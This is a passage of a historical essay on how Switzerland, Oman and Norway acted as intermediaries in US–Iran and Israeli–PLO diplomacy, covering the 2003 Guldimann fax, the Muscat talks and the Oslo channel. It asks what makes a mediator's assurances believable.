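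Switzerland also provided a secure and discreet place to meet. In February and March 1980, American diplomats met at the Hotel Bellevue in Bern with two French lawyers acting as go-betweens for moderates in the Iranian leadership. Swiss officials collected the Americans at Zurich airport, took them through customs and checked them in under false names. The two sides agreed on a sequence: an international commission of inquiry, then normal relations, then the release of the hostages. But the negotiators on the Iranian side could not commit Ayatollah Khomeini, who had the final say, and he wrecked the plan by leaving the hostages' fate to the Iranian parliament.

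President Carter then broke off relations and asked Switzerland to take on the mandate officially. Widmer dates the mandate from 24 April 1980 and the FDFA from 21 May. Welti writes that Washington asked in April and Switzerland formally accepted in May, which probably explains the difference.

On the earlier date, American commandos tried to rescue the hostages, but the mission failed in the desert and eight servicemen died. Abolhassan Bani Sadr, one of Iran's leaders, summoned Lang, who swore that nobody in Switzerland had known of the plan. Lang recalled that Bani Sadr believed him. Iran's parliament later chose Algeria, not Switzerland, to mediate the hostages' release. But in January 1981 the Americans feared that Iran would hold some of the hostages back, and the plane took off only after Lang had boarded it and collected the signatures of all 52.

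In both cases Lang could vouch from direct knowledge, first for what the Swiss had known and then for who was on the plane. But nobody in Bern had been able to vouch that an Iranian offer had Khomeini's backing.

### January 2020: a letter and a reply in one day

Before dawn on 3 January 2020, an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. That morning the Iranian foreign ministry summoned the Swiss chargé d'affaires, who was then in charge of the embassy. The chargé heard Iran's position and handed over a message from Washington, according to a Swiss statement in the Jerusalem Post's *Swiss deliver US message to Iran over Soleimani killing*. That evening the ministry called the Swiss back to collect a written answer.

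The Swiss do not disclose what they carry, so the public accounts of the letter are mostly Iranian, and they conflict. Ali Fadavi, the Guards' deputy commander, said on television that the Americans had asked Iran to keep any revenge "in proportion to what we did". He did not say how the request had arrived. BSS's *Iran* (2020), an Agence France-Presse report, also quotes the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, describing a "foolish message" that came through the Swiss. Mohsen Baharvand, a deputy foreign minister, said the Americans had demanded that Iran not respond at all and that Iran had refused at once, Israel National News reported. The difference matters because, by asking for proportion, the Americans would have accepted that some retaliation would come.

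Two days later Iran summoned the Swiss ambassador to protest at President Trump's threats, including one to strike Iranian cultural sites (Iran Watch, *Foreign Ministry Summons Swiss Envoy over Trump's Threats*, 2020). Then Iran fired missiles at an American base in Iraq. According to a New York Times account retold in Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, the Swiss embassy sent the United States an encrypted fax stating that this was Iran's retaliation for Soleimani's killing and that it would end there.

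It is unclear how much the messages achieved. Welti, who once ran the channel as ambassador, believes that it helped contain the crisis, but "can only assume" what passed through it in 2020. Fadavi dismissed the American request, saying that Washington was in no position to determine Iran's response, though an officer of the Guards could hardly have said anything else that week. The Swiss ministry made only a modest claim, telling Swissinfo in *Swiss diplomat to Tehran summoned after Iranian general killed* (2020) that the channel was "fulfilling its function". It also publicly urged both sides not to escalate.

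The fax after the missile strike is the best evidence that the channel was useful. A government that has retaliated and wants to stop needs to tell its enemy so before the enemy hits back. Both governments may already have wanted to avoid a war, in which case the Swiss helped them coordinate their restraint but did not cause it.

Switzerland did not have to vouch for much. It officially represents the United States in Iran and delivered the American letter, and Iran's foreign ministry handed over the reply itself, so both sides knew who was writing. Iran's promise to stop was also easy to check, because any further missile attack would have been obvious almost immediately.

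The channel has also lasted. Switzerland temporarily closed its Tehran embassy in June 2025, two days before American aircraft attacked three Iranian nuclear sites, but kept the mandate (Metro World News, *Why does Switzerland represent the diplomatic and consular interests*, 2025). After the American and Israeli air war began in February 2026, the Swiss foreign ministry told Reuters (2026) that the channel was still working in both directions. Switzerland closed the embassy again in March, and the Foreign Interests Section reopened on 3 May.

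An open channel is not always enough. In a 2020 briefing on a possible US–Iran hotline, the International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, said the two countries had come to the brink of war three times in eight months. It wrote that they had "no effective communication channel", although the Swiss channel had been open throughout. A diplomat can deliver a letter to a foreign ministry quickly by diplomatic standards, but that may be too slow for a naval commander who has minutes to decide whether an approaching boat is a threat.

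Keeping the channel also has drawbacks for Switzerland. Franziska Roth, a Social Democratic senator, wants the government to give up the mandate and calls it the main reason for Swiss softness towards Tehran, including a decision not to adopt certain European Union sanctions. If Roth is right, Switzerland, though neutral, has its own stake in the channel, because it needs standing just as Norway, Qatar and Oman do.

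### The Guldimann fax

On 4 May 2003, a few weeks after the United States invaded Iraq, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, faxed the State Department a cover letter and a one-page "Roadmap" listing what each side wanted from a negotiation. According to the transcription in *Iran’s ‘Golden Offer’ of 2003*, Iran's aims included an end to sanctions and American hostility, access to peaceful nuclear technology, and recognition of its security interests. In return it would discuss full transparency about its nuclear programme, action against terrorists on its territory, an end to material support for Palestinian armed groups, and the disarming of Hezbollah. The Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013* adds that three working groups would have handled disarmament, regional security and economic cooperation.

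The paper was an agenda for talks, not a treaty, but an extraordinary one if Iran's leaders meant it. Guldimann's only evidence that they did came from Sadegh Kharrazi, Iran's ambassador to France. Kharrazi was well placed, as a nephew of the foreign minister and brother-in-law of a son of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to extracts from the cover letter in *2003 Memo Says Iranian Leaders Backed Talks* (Kessler, 2007), Kharrazi claimed to have gone through every word of the paper with Khamenei, the president and the foreign minister. He said Khamenei had reservations but agreed with 85 to 90 per cent of it, and that the rest was negotiable.

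Guldimann asked exactly what Khamenei had accepted and did not get an answer. He acknowledged this in his cover letter, in a passage that Steven Rosen, a former official of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, quoted in American Thinker's *Did Iran Offer a 'Grand Bargain' in 2003?* (2008). The ambassador still recommended the offer, and wrote that he had a "clear impression" of a "strong will of the regime" to deal with the problem.

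People who knew the governments involved have since disagreed about what the document was. *The "Grand Bargain" Fax*, a set of interviews by the American documentary series Frontline, covers most of their views. Michael Rubin, who worked on Iran at the Pentagon, made the harshest case against the document in *The Guldimann Memorandum* (Washington Examiner, 2007).

| Person | Position | View of the document |
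|---|---|---|
| Flynt Leverett | Middle East director at the US National Security Council, 2002–03 | Iran's government had fully authorised it |
| Gary Sick | White House aide on Iran under Carter and Reagan | Iranians drafted it, revised it twice and took it to all the key leaders for approval |
| Richard Armitage | US deputy secretary of state, 2001–05 | Guldimann had perhaps "added a little bit to it" |
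| Michael Rubin | Iran country director at the Pentagon, 2002–04 | Guldimann's own work, developed in conversation with Kharrazi |
| Mohammad Ali Abtahi | Iranian vice-president, 2001–04 | Unclear whether all levels of the leadership agreed |
| Hossein Shariatmadari | Editor of the Iranian newspaper *Kayhan* | Khamenei had nothing to do with it, and Guldimann may have written it |

Leverett relied on the cover letter, and therefore on Kharrazi's word. Sick had better evidence because he had spoken to people who helped draft the document, though they had an interest in presenting their work as official. The document was probably at least partly Iranian, but how far Khamenei supported it remains unknown.

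Patrick Clawson, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, thought the choice of people was damning. Kharrazi had earlier lost his post as deputy foreign minister over unauthorised contacts with Americans, so Iran could easily have disowned anything he said. The State Department remembered the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, when Washington dealt with apparent Iranian officials whom Tehran could disavow. Vali Nasr, a scholar of Iran, thought the approach was meant to be deniable. Iran had helped the United States in Afghanistan, and President Bush had then included it in his "axis of evil", so the reformists wanted a sign of American interest before they took a bigger risk.

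Armitage's explanation was that Guldimann, the Swiss ambassador, was "so intent on bettering relations" that officials could not tell "where the Iranian message ended and the Swiss message may begin". This is very close to Kydd's argument that nobody can rely on the assurances of a mediator that merely likes agreements. Swiss neutrality did not help, because the Americans suspected Guldimann of wanting a deal too much, not of favouring Iran.

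### Messenger or policy

The two episodes suggest that a neutral carrier offers speed, continuity and a clear legal role, but may be unable to vouch for the sender when it is unclear who has agreed to what. A serious objection to using 2003 as evidence of that limit is that, on another account, the offer failed because powerful people in Washington did not want to talk to Iran and would have rejected it whoever had brought it.

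Much evidence supports that account. Lawrence Wilkerson, chief of staff to Secretary of State Colin Powell, told the BBC that the State Department was keen on the proposal until it reached Vice President Cheney's office, where the view that "We don't talk to evil" prevailed (Christian Science Monitor, *Cheney rejected Iran's offer of concessions in 2003*). John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, told Powell the proposal was a bad idea. He thought Iran would never voluntarily give up its nuclear ambitions, and no Swiss assurance could have met that objection. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, argued that the administration had no agreed Iran policy, so it could not agree on a reply (Arms Control Wonk, *Iran's May 2003 Offer*, 2006). Instead, it complained that the Swiss had overstepped their mandate.

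The timing of the doubts also suggests a political motive. In March 2004 the Financial Times quoted an American official who said that the administration did not question the proposal's authenticity. According to Rosen, the State Department first expressed scepticism on the record in February 2007, when a spokesman called the document "a creative exercise on the part of the Swiss ambassador". By then critics were accusing the administration of having missed a historic chance, which gave it a reason to blame the ambassador.

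On the other side, Armitage says that he and Powell wanted an opening to Iran but gave the fax little weight, because it did not match what Iranian officials were telling Americans face to face. Wilkerson, whose BBC interview is a main source for the policy explanation, later confirmed that the State Department's Iran experts had been unhappy with the text. Rosen counts at least 24 direct meetings between senior officials of the two countries from January 2001 to the day of the fax. The last, between Zarif and the American envoy Zalmay Khalilzad in Geneva, was the day before the fax arrived.

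Clawson argues that if Iran had been serious, it would have made the offer through its direct meetings with Khalilzad. But by Clawson's own account, Khalilzad met Zarif again about a week after the fax, and could easily have asked him whether Khamenei stood behind the paper. If Washington had wanted a deal and doubted the messenger, it would probably have asked.

Washington's policy is therefore enough to explain why the fax got no reply, and the 2003 episode does not show that a better broker would have changed the outcome. The neutral ambassador tried and failed to establish what the supreme leader had agreed to, which left even the officials who favoured talks with little to use against Cheney. The attempt failed because it depended on a single intermediary, and an interested state with no better access to Khamenei would have had the same trouble. Welti argues that only a widely trusted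 state with a fairly independent foreign policy can do this kind of work, and doubts that Pakistan qualifies, because it bombed Iranian territory in 2024. Yet Swissinfo's *Iran, US to pursue technical talks in Switzerland* (2026) reported that when American and Iranian negotiators met at Bürgenstock in June 2026, Switzerland hosted while Qatar and Pakistan mediated. A broker can also avoid having to vouch for a document by getting authorised officials into the same room, as Oman did.

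## How Oman brought American and Iranian officials together

The Omani channel began in May 2009, when Salem al-Ismaily, a businessman and envoy for Oman's ruler, Sultan Qaboos, visited Dennis Ross, the State Department's special adviser on Iran. He brought a sheet of paper that, like the Swiss fax of 2003, nobody in Washington could authenticate. According to The New York Times' *For Hillary Clinton and John Kerry, Divergent Paths to Iran Nuclear Talks* (2016), it outlined an Iranian offer to negotiate on several issues, including the nuclear programme and support for Hezbollah. Ross viewed such proposals with "a small ton of salt", but he had dealt with Omani officials in the 1990s and knew that their ties to Iran were genuine. He passed the paper to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton with a memo full of caveats, and she told him to keep talking to Ismaily.

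A few weeks later Iran violently suppressed protests over a disputed presidential election, and the White House moved from engagement to sanctions. The Omanis kept trying. By the time Iran and six world powers reached an interim nuclear agreement on 24 November 2013, Oman had carried messages, vouched for both governments, lent them a villa and helped hide their officials from the press. It had also given each government several chances to check Oman's claims before risking much, which the Swiss ambassador could not do in 2003.

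### Prisoners first

In July 2009 Iranian guards arrested three Americans who had been hiking along the border with Iraqi Kurdistan. Ismaily negotiated their release, and Oman paid bail of roughly $500,000 for each. Iran freed one in September 2010 and the other two a year later. According to Eizenstat, in *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal*, the releases convinced the Obama administration that Qaboos's influence could produce results in Tehran. Before Clinton visited Muscat, the Omani capital, in October 2011, American officials said she would thank the sultan for his help (*Clinton holds talks with Omani ruler* (2011)).

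Iran was running a similar test. Its foreign minister at the time, Ali Akbar Salehi, described the channel in a 2015 interview with the newspaper *Iran*, translated by MEMRI, a group that monitors Middle Eastern media. Salehi said Iran had wanted Oman's help in freeing Iranians held in Britain and the United States. When he later asked the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, for permission to use Oman as a go-between, he cited Oman's record of bringing such prisoners home.

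A prisoner release is a useful test because it can't be faked, but this one proved only that Ismaily could reach people in Tehran who had power over prisoners. It did not show that Khamenei wanted a nuclear deal, so the Americans asked about that separately. In December 2010 Ross and Puneet Talwar, a White House official, flew secretly to Oman. Qaboos told them that he had visited Khamenei and was confident that Iran was serious. Clinton heard Qaboos's case in January 2011 and agreed to explore it, though she thought it was unlikely to succeed. Over the next few months President Obama called Qaboos twice to ask whether he could produce Iranians who spoke with Khamenei's authority.

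### A senator's messages and a sultan's signature

John Kerry, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had met Ismaily while trying to free the hikers. With the administration's consent, he discussed a secret channel with Qaboos in December 2011 and January 2012. According to Eizenstat, Qaboos told Kerry that Khamenei had taken the nuclear programme away from hardliners on Iran's national security council and given it to Salehi, whom he trusted.

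In his own account, Salehi called Khamenei his "only supporter" but said that he still had to coordinate with the council's head, Saeed Jalili, and other bodies, and that this delayed the talks. Qaboos seems to have been right about whom Khamenei trusted but to have overestimated how much Salehi controlled.

Meanwhile, Salehi was testing the Americans. An Omani official had given one of his deputies a handwritten letter stating that Washington wanted to negotiate. Salehi did not know the official and ignored the letter. A month or two later, the director of Iran's national tanker company returned from a business trip to Oman with the same message from Ismaily. Salehi gave the director a note with four demands, including recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium, reasoning that the Americans would have to accept them if they were sincere. The reply was that the Americans could easily settle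 all of them.

Salehi still wanted something official. According to Iran Times, he told NBC in 2016 that Iran could not rely on the "verbal note of a person". Sultan Qaboos then signed a letter himself, which tied the message to his reputation and gave Salehi something to show Khamenei. Khamenei said that Iran could not trust the Americans, but he agreed to talks on conditions. The talks had to deal only with the nuclear issue and must not drag on, and the United States had to recognise enrichment. Salehi declined to reveal a fourth condition. Khamenei expected the first or second meeting to show whether the Americans were serious.

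The easy American answer to Salehi's demands probably did not come from Obama, whose administration still opposed Iranian enrichment and was debating whether to relent. Kerry was sending Iran messages through Ismaily at about this time. Several former officials told The New York Times that Kerry had indicated the United States would acknowledge a right to enrich, which he denies. Salehi remembered the Omani in contact with the Americans as a friend of Kerry's. The answer may therefore have been Kerry's position, or Ismaily's optimistic version of it.

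Clinton and Obama worried that Iran would think Kerry spoke for the president, just as the State Department had wondered, after the 2003 fax, whom the Swiss ambassador's Iranian contact spoke for. In the spring of 2012 Obama decided the executive branch should take over. Some officials said Clinton sent her own team to Oman as much to rein in Kerry as to engage Iran.

Each government had also heard that the other was asking for talks. Ismaily had brought Ross what he described as an Iranian offer. But Khamenei said in a 2015 speech, reported in *Iranian Officials Reveal* (Savyon, Carmon and Mansharof), that Qaboos had brought him a request from Obama for negotiations. Both accounts may have been true at different times. The two accounts also suited a broker who wanted the meeting to happen, because neither leader had to feel that he had asked first.

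### Two meetings in Muscat

Jake Sullivan, an aide to Clinton, recalled in an interview for the Obama Presidency Oral History's *Oman* collection that Iran offered to send a delegation to Oman in July 2012, and that the United States was asked whether it would come too. Sullivan quietly left Clinton's delegation in Paris and took a commercial flight to Muscat. Harvard Kennedy School quotes him as saying this was his first secret meeting with Iranian representatives about a nuclear deal, although early press reports, such as WBUR (2013), dated mid-level meetings in Muscat to 2011.

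The talks were slow because interpreters had to translate every statement. The two sides also could not agree on enrichment. Iran said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, while the Americans said it could import enriched uranium but not make its own. Sullivan told The World's *Things That Go Boom* (2019) that when he rejoined Clinton in Mongolia, he had to report in guarded language because somebody might overhear them in their yurt. Clinton decided to continue the talks.

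After July, Oman went back to carrying messages. Salehi said the Omani mediator travelled to Iran, then told the Americans what he had heard, all without official letters. The next meeting took place in early March 2013, and this time Deputy Secretary of State William Burns led the American team.

Oman did more to hide this meeting. According to a report by the journalist Laura Rozen, which EA WorldView reproduced at length, the Americans stayed at a seaside villa belonging to the sultan and met the Iranians only there, so they never had to go out. Iran published nothing about the visit of its deputy foreign minister, Ali Asghar Khaji. The following week, Omani media covered a visit by Iran's foreign ministry spokesman so heavily that Rozen thought it looked almost like a decoy.

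Qaboos also pressed the Americans to keep going when Burns was discouraged by what he saw as wildly unrealistic Iranian expectations. In *The Death of a Temperate Leader in an Intemperate Region* (2020), Burns recalled the sultan replying that neither side trusted the other but that "you must persist", because otherwise there would be a conflict that everyone would lose. Burns also credited the Omanis with helping each side avoid misreading the other. Oman therefore did somewhat more than a pure facilitator would, though there is little sign that it proposed terms of its own.

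### Where the American and Iranian accounts differ

Salehi did not attend these meetings, and his version conflicts with the American one on several points.

| Question | American accounts | Salehi's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who led the American team in July 2012? | Sullivan and Talwar; Burns first came in March 2013 | Burns |
| Did the Americans expect the Iranians to come? | Yes, Iran had offered to send a delegation | No, they said that they "thought Oman was joking" |
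| Who wanted to wait until after the American election in November 2012? | Iran | The United States |
| What did the March 2013 meeting achieve? | Frank discussion but little progress | A "positive meeting" |
| What did Burns concede on enrichment? | Openness to a limited programme | Official recognition of Iran's right |

The American account of who led the 2012 team is almost certainly correct. American sources told Al-Monitor that Talwar and Sullivan held the preparatory meetings to find out whether a channel led by Burns was possible. *Vanishing adviser reappears as Iran policy player* (MPR News, 2013) also reports that Burns did not join Sullivan until March 2013. In *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (2016), Burns said the direct conversation began that month. Salehi was speaking three years after the event and may have conflated the two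 meetings.

The difference affects how to interpret each side's efforts to test the other. When asked how the Americans could know that the Iranian envoys had authority, Salehi said Iran had shown it was serious by sending a deputy foreign minister. If Khaji also led the first Iranian team, as Salehi says, he outranked the American officials he met in July 2012. Iran would then have taken the larger risk at that meeting, and the Americans would have matched it eight months later.

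The remark about Oman joking is harder to take literally. Sullivan is unlikely to have travelled so far for a meeting he did not think would happen. But Salehi also quotes the Americans as saying that they had come only to see whether Iran was truly willing to negotiate, which is close to American recollections. Wendy Sherman, then a senior State Department official, said in the Obama Presidency Oral History that the department sent Talwar and Sullivan "to find out". The Americans were probably surprised to face an authorised delegation, and somebody at the table, or Khaji in reporting to Tehran, exaggerated their surprise.

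Each government had domestic reasons to blame the other for the delay. JCFA's *Is There a Secret US-Iran Agreement?* describes an October 2012 newspaper report in which American officials said Iran had insisted on waiting until after the election. Salehi said the Americans postponed, though he admitted disputes in Tehran had already stopped him from sending a team. By both accounts, neither side was ready that autumn.

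### What the offer on enrichment changed

Obama's position had shifted between the two meetings. Eizenstat gives several reasons: an attack would set Iran's programme back by three years at most and might push it underground, sanctions had hurt the economy without stopping the centrifuges, and the other powers negotiating with Iran already accepted limited enrichment. Obama therefore had Burns say in Muscat that Washington could also accept limited enrichment if Iran took serious steps to show that the programme was peaceful.

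Khaji responded harshly, objecting to American talk of carrots and sticks ("Iranians are not donkeys!"). He wanted recognition of a right to enrich uranium, which Burns was not prepared to give. Recognition mattered because a foreign government that merely tolerates a programme can later change its mind. Iran had lost its supply of enriched uranium after the 1979 revolution and did not want to depend on anyone's goodwill again.

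Even so, the offer made a bargain possible. In July 2012 the two sides had disagreed about whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. After March 2013 they could discuss how much enrichment to allow, under what inspection and in return for which sanctions relief. The main talks between Iran and the six powers had not reached such questions. An American official told Rozen that the March meeting made little progress because Iran's leaders were not really interested. Soon afterwards, Khamenei's office told Salehi to stop until after Iran's presidential election in June.

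Before the pause, according to Salehi, Qaboos wrote to Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, that the American representative had announced official recognition of Iran's enrichment rights. He sent Obama the same letter. If Eizenstat is right about what Burns said, either Salehi remembered the letter too favourably or Qaboos overstated the concession. Sending both leaders the same text was a sensible safeguard, because Washington could object to wording it thought wrong. Ambiguity about the concession may have helped Salehi, who had to show sceptics in Tehran that the talks had produced something.

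### From Rouhani's election to Geneva

According to AP, Kerry, by now secretary of state, visited Oman in May to keep the channel open, on a trip officially about a military sale. Hassan Rouhani won the June election after promising to repair Iran's foreign relations. When Salehi told him about the secret talks, Rouhani "could not believe it". He then asked Qaboos to restart them. Good Morning America reported that Qaboos went to Tehran in late August to see Khamenei.

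The new Iranian negotiators, Abbas Araghchi and Majid Takht-Ravanchi, spoke English, so the talks went faster. They also had more authority than the Iranians Burns had met in March, who he thought could only explore. The new foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, had close ties to Khamenei and chose deputies who could bargain. The Americans no longer needed Oman to vouch for the negotiators' authority, since they could judge it by what the Iranians agreed to.

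In September the two sides accepted a plan to freeze the nuclear programme first and negotiate a full settlement later. Iran wanted all $18 billion of its frozen oil revenues, but the Americans would go no higher than $4 billion. In October, with Sherman now present, they drafted an interim agreement in only two days in Muscat. By then Oman was mainly providing the villa and privacy.

The formal talks moved to Geneva in November. Burns and Sullivan stayed at a separate hotel and used service lifts, and the State Department left their names off the delegation list. Under the final agreement, Iran froze and partly rolled back its programme, and the United States released $4.2 billion in oil revenues. The agreement used compromise wording about Iran's "right" to enrich.

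### Did Oman's stake make it more believable?

Oman had a great deal to lose from a war. It shares the Strait of Hormuz with Iran, which had threatened to close it. In January 2011, days before Clinton came to see Qaboos, Iran's interior minister visited Muscat to discuss the safety of Gulf oil routes (AP's *Iran official holds security talks in Oman* (2011)). Oman also had commercial dealings with Iran, which is how a tanker executive came to carry Salehi's four demands. In 2012 an Israeli attack on Iran seemed possible, and it could have drawn in American forces, some of which used Omani bases.

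These stakes explain why Qaboos persisted for more than four years, but it is less clear that they made him believable. In Kydd's models, a mediator that fears war has a motive to say whatever keeps the parties talking. Oman's messages do seem to have made each side look readier for a deal than it was. Qaboos overestimated Salehi's control of nuclear policy, Salehi received a suspiciously easy answer to his demands, and the letter on enrichment may have promised more than Burns had offered.

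The best counterargument is that a serious deception would have harmed Oman. Qaboos had spent decades cultivating both governments, and Oman would remain Iran's neighbour whatever happened. If no Iranian delegation had come to Muscat in July 2012, Clinton's doubts would have looked justified and Qaboos's standing in Washington would have suffered. A failed meeting might even have strengthened the case for attacking Iran. So Oman had reason to be truthful about whether an authorised delegation would come, even if it was optimistic about what that delegation might accept.

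Oman's access to Iran's leaders probably mattered more than its stake in avoiding war. Qaboos could talk to Khamenei in person, which the Swiss ambassador had not managed in 2003. Several of Iran's neighbours feared war as Oman did but had no such access. Oman's stake and its access were connected, though, because it had kept up relations with Tehran partly for its own safety.

Neither government had to rely on Oman's word for long, either. The Americans could see the hikers come home, the Iranians could ask for the sultan's signature, and after July 2012 the two sides could question each other directly. A somewhat unreliable broker can be useful if the parties can check each claim easily and soon.

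### Sanctions, Obama and Rouhani

A rival explanation is that Oman deserves little credit because the American and Iranian governments already wanted a deal, and Muscat was simply where they met. *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran* (Burns, 2015) reports that by early 2013 Iran's oil exports and its currency had both lost half their value. Obama judged that this was the moment to test direct talks, and he then changed American policy on enrichment. Iranians elected Rouhani, who wanted sanctions lifted and persuaded Khamenei that without relief the unrest of 2009 might return.

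The explanation fits the autumn of 2013 well. The channel had produced little when Iran's negotiators lacked authority, but it produced a great deal within weeks of Rouhani taking office. The explanation fits the start of the talks less well, because Khamenei approved them before July 2012, about a year before Rouhani's election. That was also before Iran's currency crisis in October 2012, although earlier sanctions were already hurting Iran. Sullivan later said that Rouhani's election was "not irrelevant" to nuclear diplomacy but not "dispositive" either (CSIS's *U.S. Grand Strategy in the Middle East*).

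The two governments had other ways to communicate. Obama had exchanged letters with Khamenei, American and Iranian diplomats had spoken at the United Nations, and the Swiss channel was open. Khaji dealt regularly with the Swiss about American interests. But in February 2013 the Iranians avoided a bilateral meeting alongside the six-power talks in Kazakhstan because they feared it would become public. Oman offered several days of private conversation, which Khamenei had already permitted.

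Burns probably overstated Oman's role when he wrote, after Qaboos died in 2020, that there would have been no nuclear accord without the sultan's early efforts. Kerry and Zarif met openly in New York in September 2013, and Obama telephoned Rouhani the next day, so direct talks would likely have followed Rouhani's election anyway. Without Oman, though, the Americans would not yet have conveyed their shift on enrichment when those talks began, and Iran was adding centrifuges every month. According to Eizenstat, Burns also thought that starting early, under Ahmadinejad, made Khamenei less inclined to suspect the Americans of exploiting a more moderate president.

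### The cost of hiding the talks

Obama told Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, about the channel on 30 September 2013, but mentioned only the two meetings held since Rouhani took office. The White House had promised to tell allies about substantive discussions, and it did not count the March meeting as one. But in March Burns had told Iran that the United States was open to limited enrichment, a concession Israel would have wanted to know about.

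Israel discovered the Muscat talks early in 2013, according to Axios' *Netanyahu rejected an Omani proposal for Israel-Iran talks in 2013*. Netanyahu's national security adviser, Yaakov Amidror, told his American counterpart that it was insulting to think Israel would not find out, and said that the Americans had "more or less cheated us". Ross recalled earlier warnings in the Obama Presidency Oral History. He said that somebody asked him how one secret trip had gone soon after he made it, and that he lost an internal debate in which Israel's presence in Oman came up. The talks stayed out of the newspapers, but the Americans failed to hide them from Israel, the ally most offended by the secrecy.

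The day after Obama's briefing, Netanyahu called Rouhani a "wolf in sheep's clothing" at the United Nations. He would almost certainly have opposed the agreement anyway, but being deceived gave him another grievance and made American assurances about the rest of the negotiation harder to believe.

The other negotiating powers were annoyed too. AP reported that the Americans briefed them soon after briefing Netanyahu, while Eizenstat says Sherman told them after the October round, when the draft already existed. In November France balked at a proposed deal. The powers then toughened the text, which upset Zarif, who doubted that Tehran would accept it. Iran had bargained for weeks with a government that could not commit its partners, and because the talks were secret, this problem did not surface until the end.

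The secrecy also drew criticism in the United States. The State Department deleted footage of a December 2013 briefing at which a reporter had asked about secret talks with Iran, according to a column by David Ignatius in Jewish World Review. Ignatius also discussed the charge that the White House had played up the talks after Rouhani's election and obscured the earlier ones to make the deal easier to sell. Burns defends the secrecy by arguing that after 35 years without sustained contact, public talks would have been extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. That seems right for 2012 and March 2013, but it is a weaker reason for giving Israel only a partial account in September.

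The harm that secrecy did to US relations with the Gulf states is harder to separate from those states' other worries. Burns said in 2016 that the United States needed to reassure its traditional Sunni Arab partners, who were anxious about a more self-confident Iran. He was talking about Iran's power after the deal, which those governments would have feared even if Washington had told them everything.

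Oman's own diplomacy suffered most clearly in Israel. A few weeks after Rouhani's victory, the head of Mossad, Tamir Pardo, brought Netanyahu an offer from Qaboos to host a secret channel between Israel and Iran. The Omanis argued that talking could reduce tension even without an agreement, and that the American talks might go better if Israel and Iran were talking too. Pardo and other senior Mossad officials thought the offer was serious and worth exploring. Amidror thought that Oman wanted to be involved in everything and that the plan was meant only to give cover to the Americans and Iranians.

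Netanyahu refused because he believed that accepting would legitimise the American channel. Some of the former Israeli officials involved still think Iran would have taken part and that Israel missed a chance to reduce the danger of war. Israel had dealt secretly with Oman for decades and valued its discretion, but Amidror thought Oman had become part of the deception by hosting the American talks.

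## Norway and the Oslo talks: what a weak mediator does to an unequal negotiation

The United States and Iran could each have left the Muscat talks and carried on much as before. Israel and the PLO, which met in Norway in 1993, were far less equal. Israel held the land under discussion. The PLO had lost its funding from the Gulf states, and much of its political standing, because it seemed to support Saddam Hussein after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Norway could not change this imbalance, and the Norwegian historian Hilde Henriksen Waage argues that it therefore spent much of its effort getting the PLO to make concessions.

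The PLO had nevertheless asked for Norway. Waage (2005), in *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks*, traces the idea to the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, who first proposed a Norwegian channel in 1979 and raised it several more times in the 1980s. Norway was one of Israel's closest friends in Europe and kept its dealings with the PLO to a minimum. Arafat wanted Norway partly because of its ties to Israel and the United States. Israel was more likely to believe a friend, much as Kydd's theory would suggest.

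Israel showed no interest until 1992. By then the official peace talks in Washington, which excluded the PLO, had stalled because the Palestinian delegates from the West Bank and Gaza would not move forward without it. Israel also had a new Labor government, and its foreign minister, Shimon Peres, thought a weakened PLO would settle. Peres's deputy, Yossi Beilin, accepted a Norwegian offer to host secret talks, which would let Israel find out what the PLO wanted without committing itself.

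### A research institute as cover

The offer came through Fafo, a Norwegian research institute that was studying living conditions in the West Bank and Gaza, so its director, Terje Rød-Larsen, had ordinary reasons to travel there and meet people on both sides. In February 1992 Ahmed Qurei, a senior PLO official usually called Abu Ala, raised with him the possibility of Norwegian involvement. Rød-Larsen was married to Mona Juul, a diplomat in the foreign minister's secretariat, and Jan Egeland, by now deputy foreign minister, supported the project. Fafo could therefore act for the state while looking like a private institute.

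Abu Ala and two aides met two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, in a small Norwegian town on 20 January 1993. Beilin was the only Israeli official who knew about the meeting at the time. Peres and the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, learned of it afterwards. If a newspaper had found out, Israel could have described the meeting as a seminar attended by two professors.

The Norwegians stayed out of the room during the talks, but they booked flights and hotels, paid the bills, and chose isolated places where the participants had to eat and walk together. The ground rules required total secrecy, forbade dwelling on past grievances, and allowed either side to take back anything it had said. Waage does not call the talks a back channel at this stage, because their purpose was to produce ideas for the negotiators in Washington.

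The academic cover protected Israel more than it protected the PLO. The three Palestinians were PLO officials who answered to Arafat, but the Israelis they met were two professors. The Palestinians did not know whether Peres and Rabin were aware of the talks. When Abu Ala pressed the Norwegians about this, Rød-Larsen, a researcher, flew to Israel, saw Beilin, a deputy minister, and came back with assurances that Israel was serious. The PLO relied on those assurances for several months.

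### From seminar to negotiation

In early May Abu Ala told Rød-Larsen that the PLO would stop negotiating unless Israel sent officials. Norway's new foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, surprised both sides by attending the round of 8–9 May and joining the discussion. With a minister and PLO officials at the table, Israel could hardly keep sending academics. It appointed Uri Savir, the most senior official in its foreign ministry, as chief negotiator. Yoel Singer, a lawyer who had spent twenty years with the Israeli army, joined him soon afterwards.

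The academics and the PLO had completed a joint draft at Sarpsborg in March. The Palestinians expected to negotiate from it, but Singer wrote a new one.

| Question | Sarpsborg draft, March 1993 | Singer's draft, July 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza | Complete Israeli withdrawal, then a temporary Egyptian trusteeship or a UN or multinational mandate | Palestinian autonomy without a trusteeship; the army leaves except from the settlements |
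| West Bank | Gradual transfer of powers to the Palestinians | Partial autonomy in the main towns, starting with Jericho |
| Security | Not among the draft's main points | Israel stays responsible, and decides alone how its troops redeploy |
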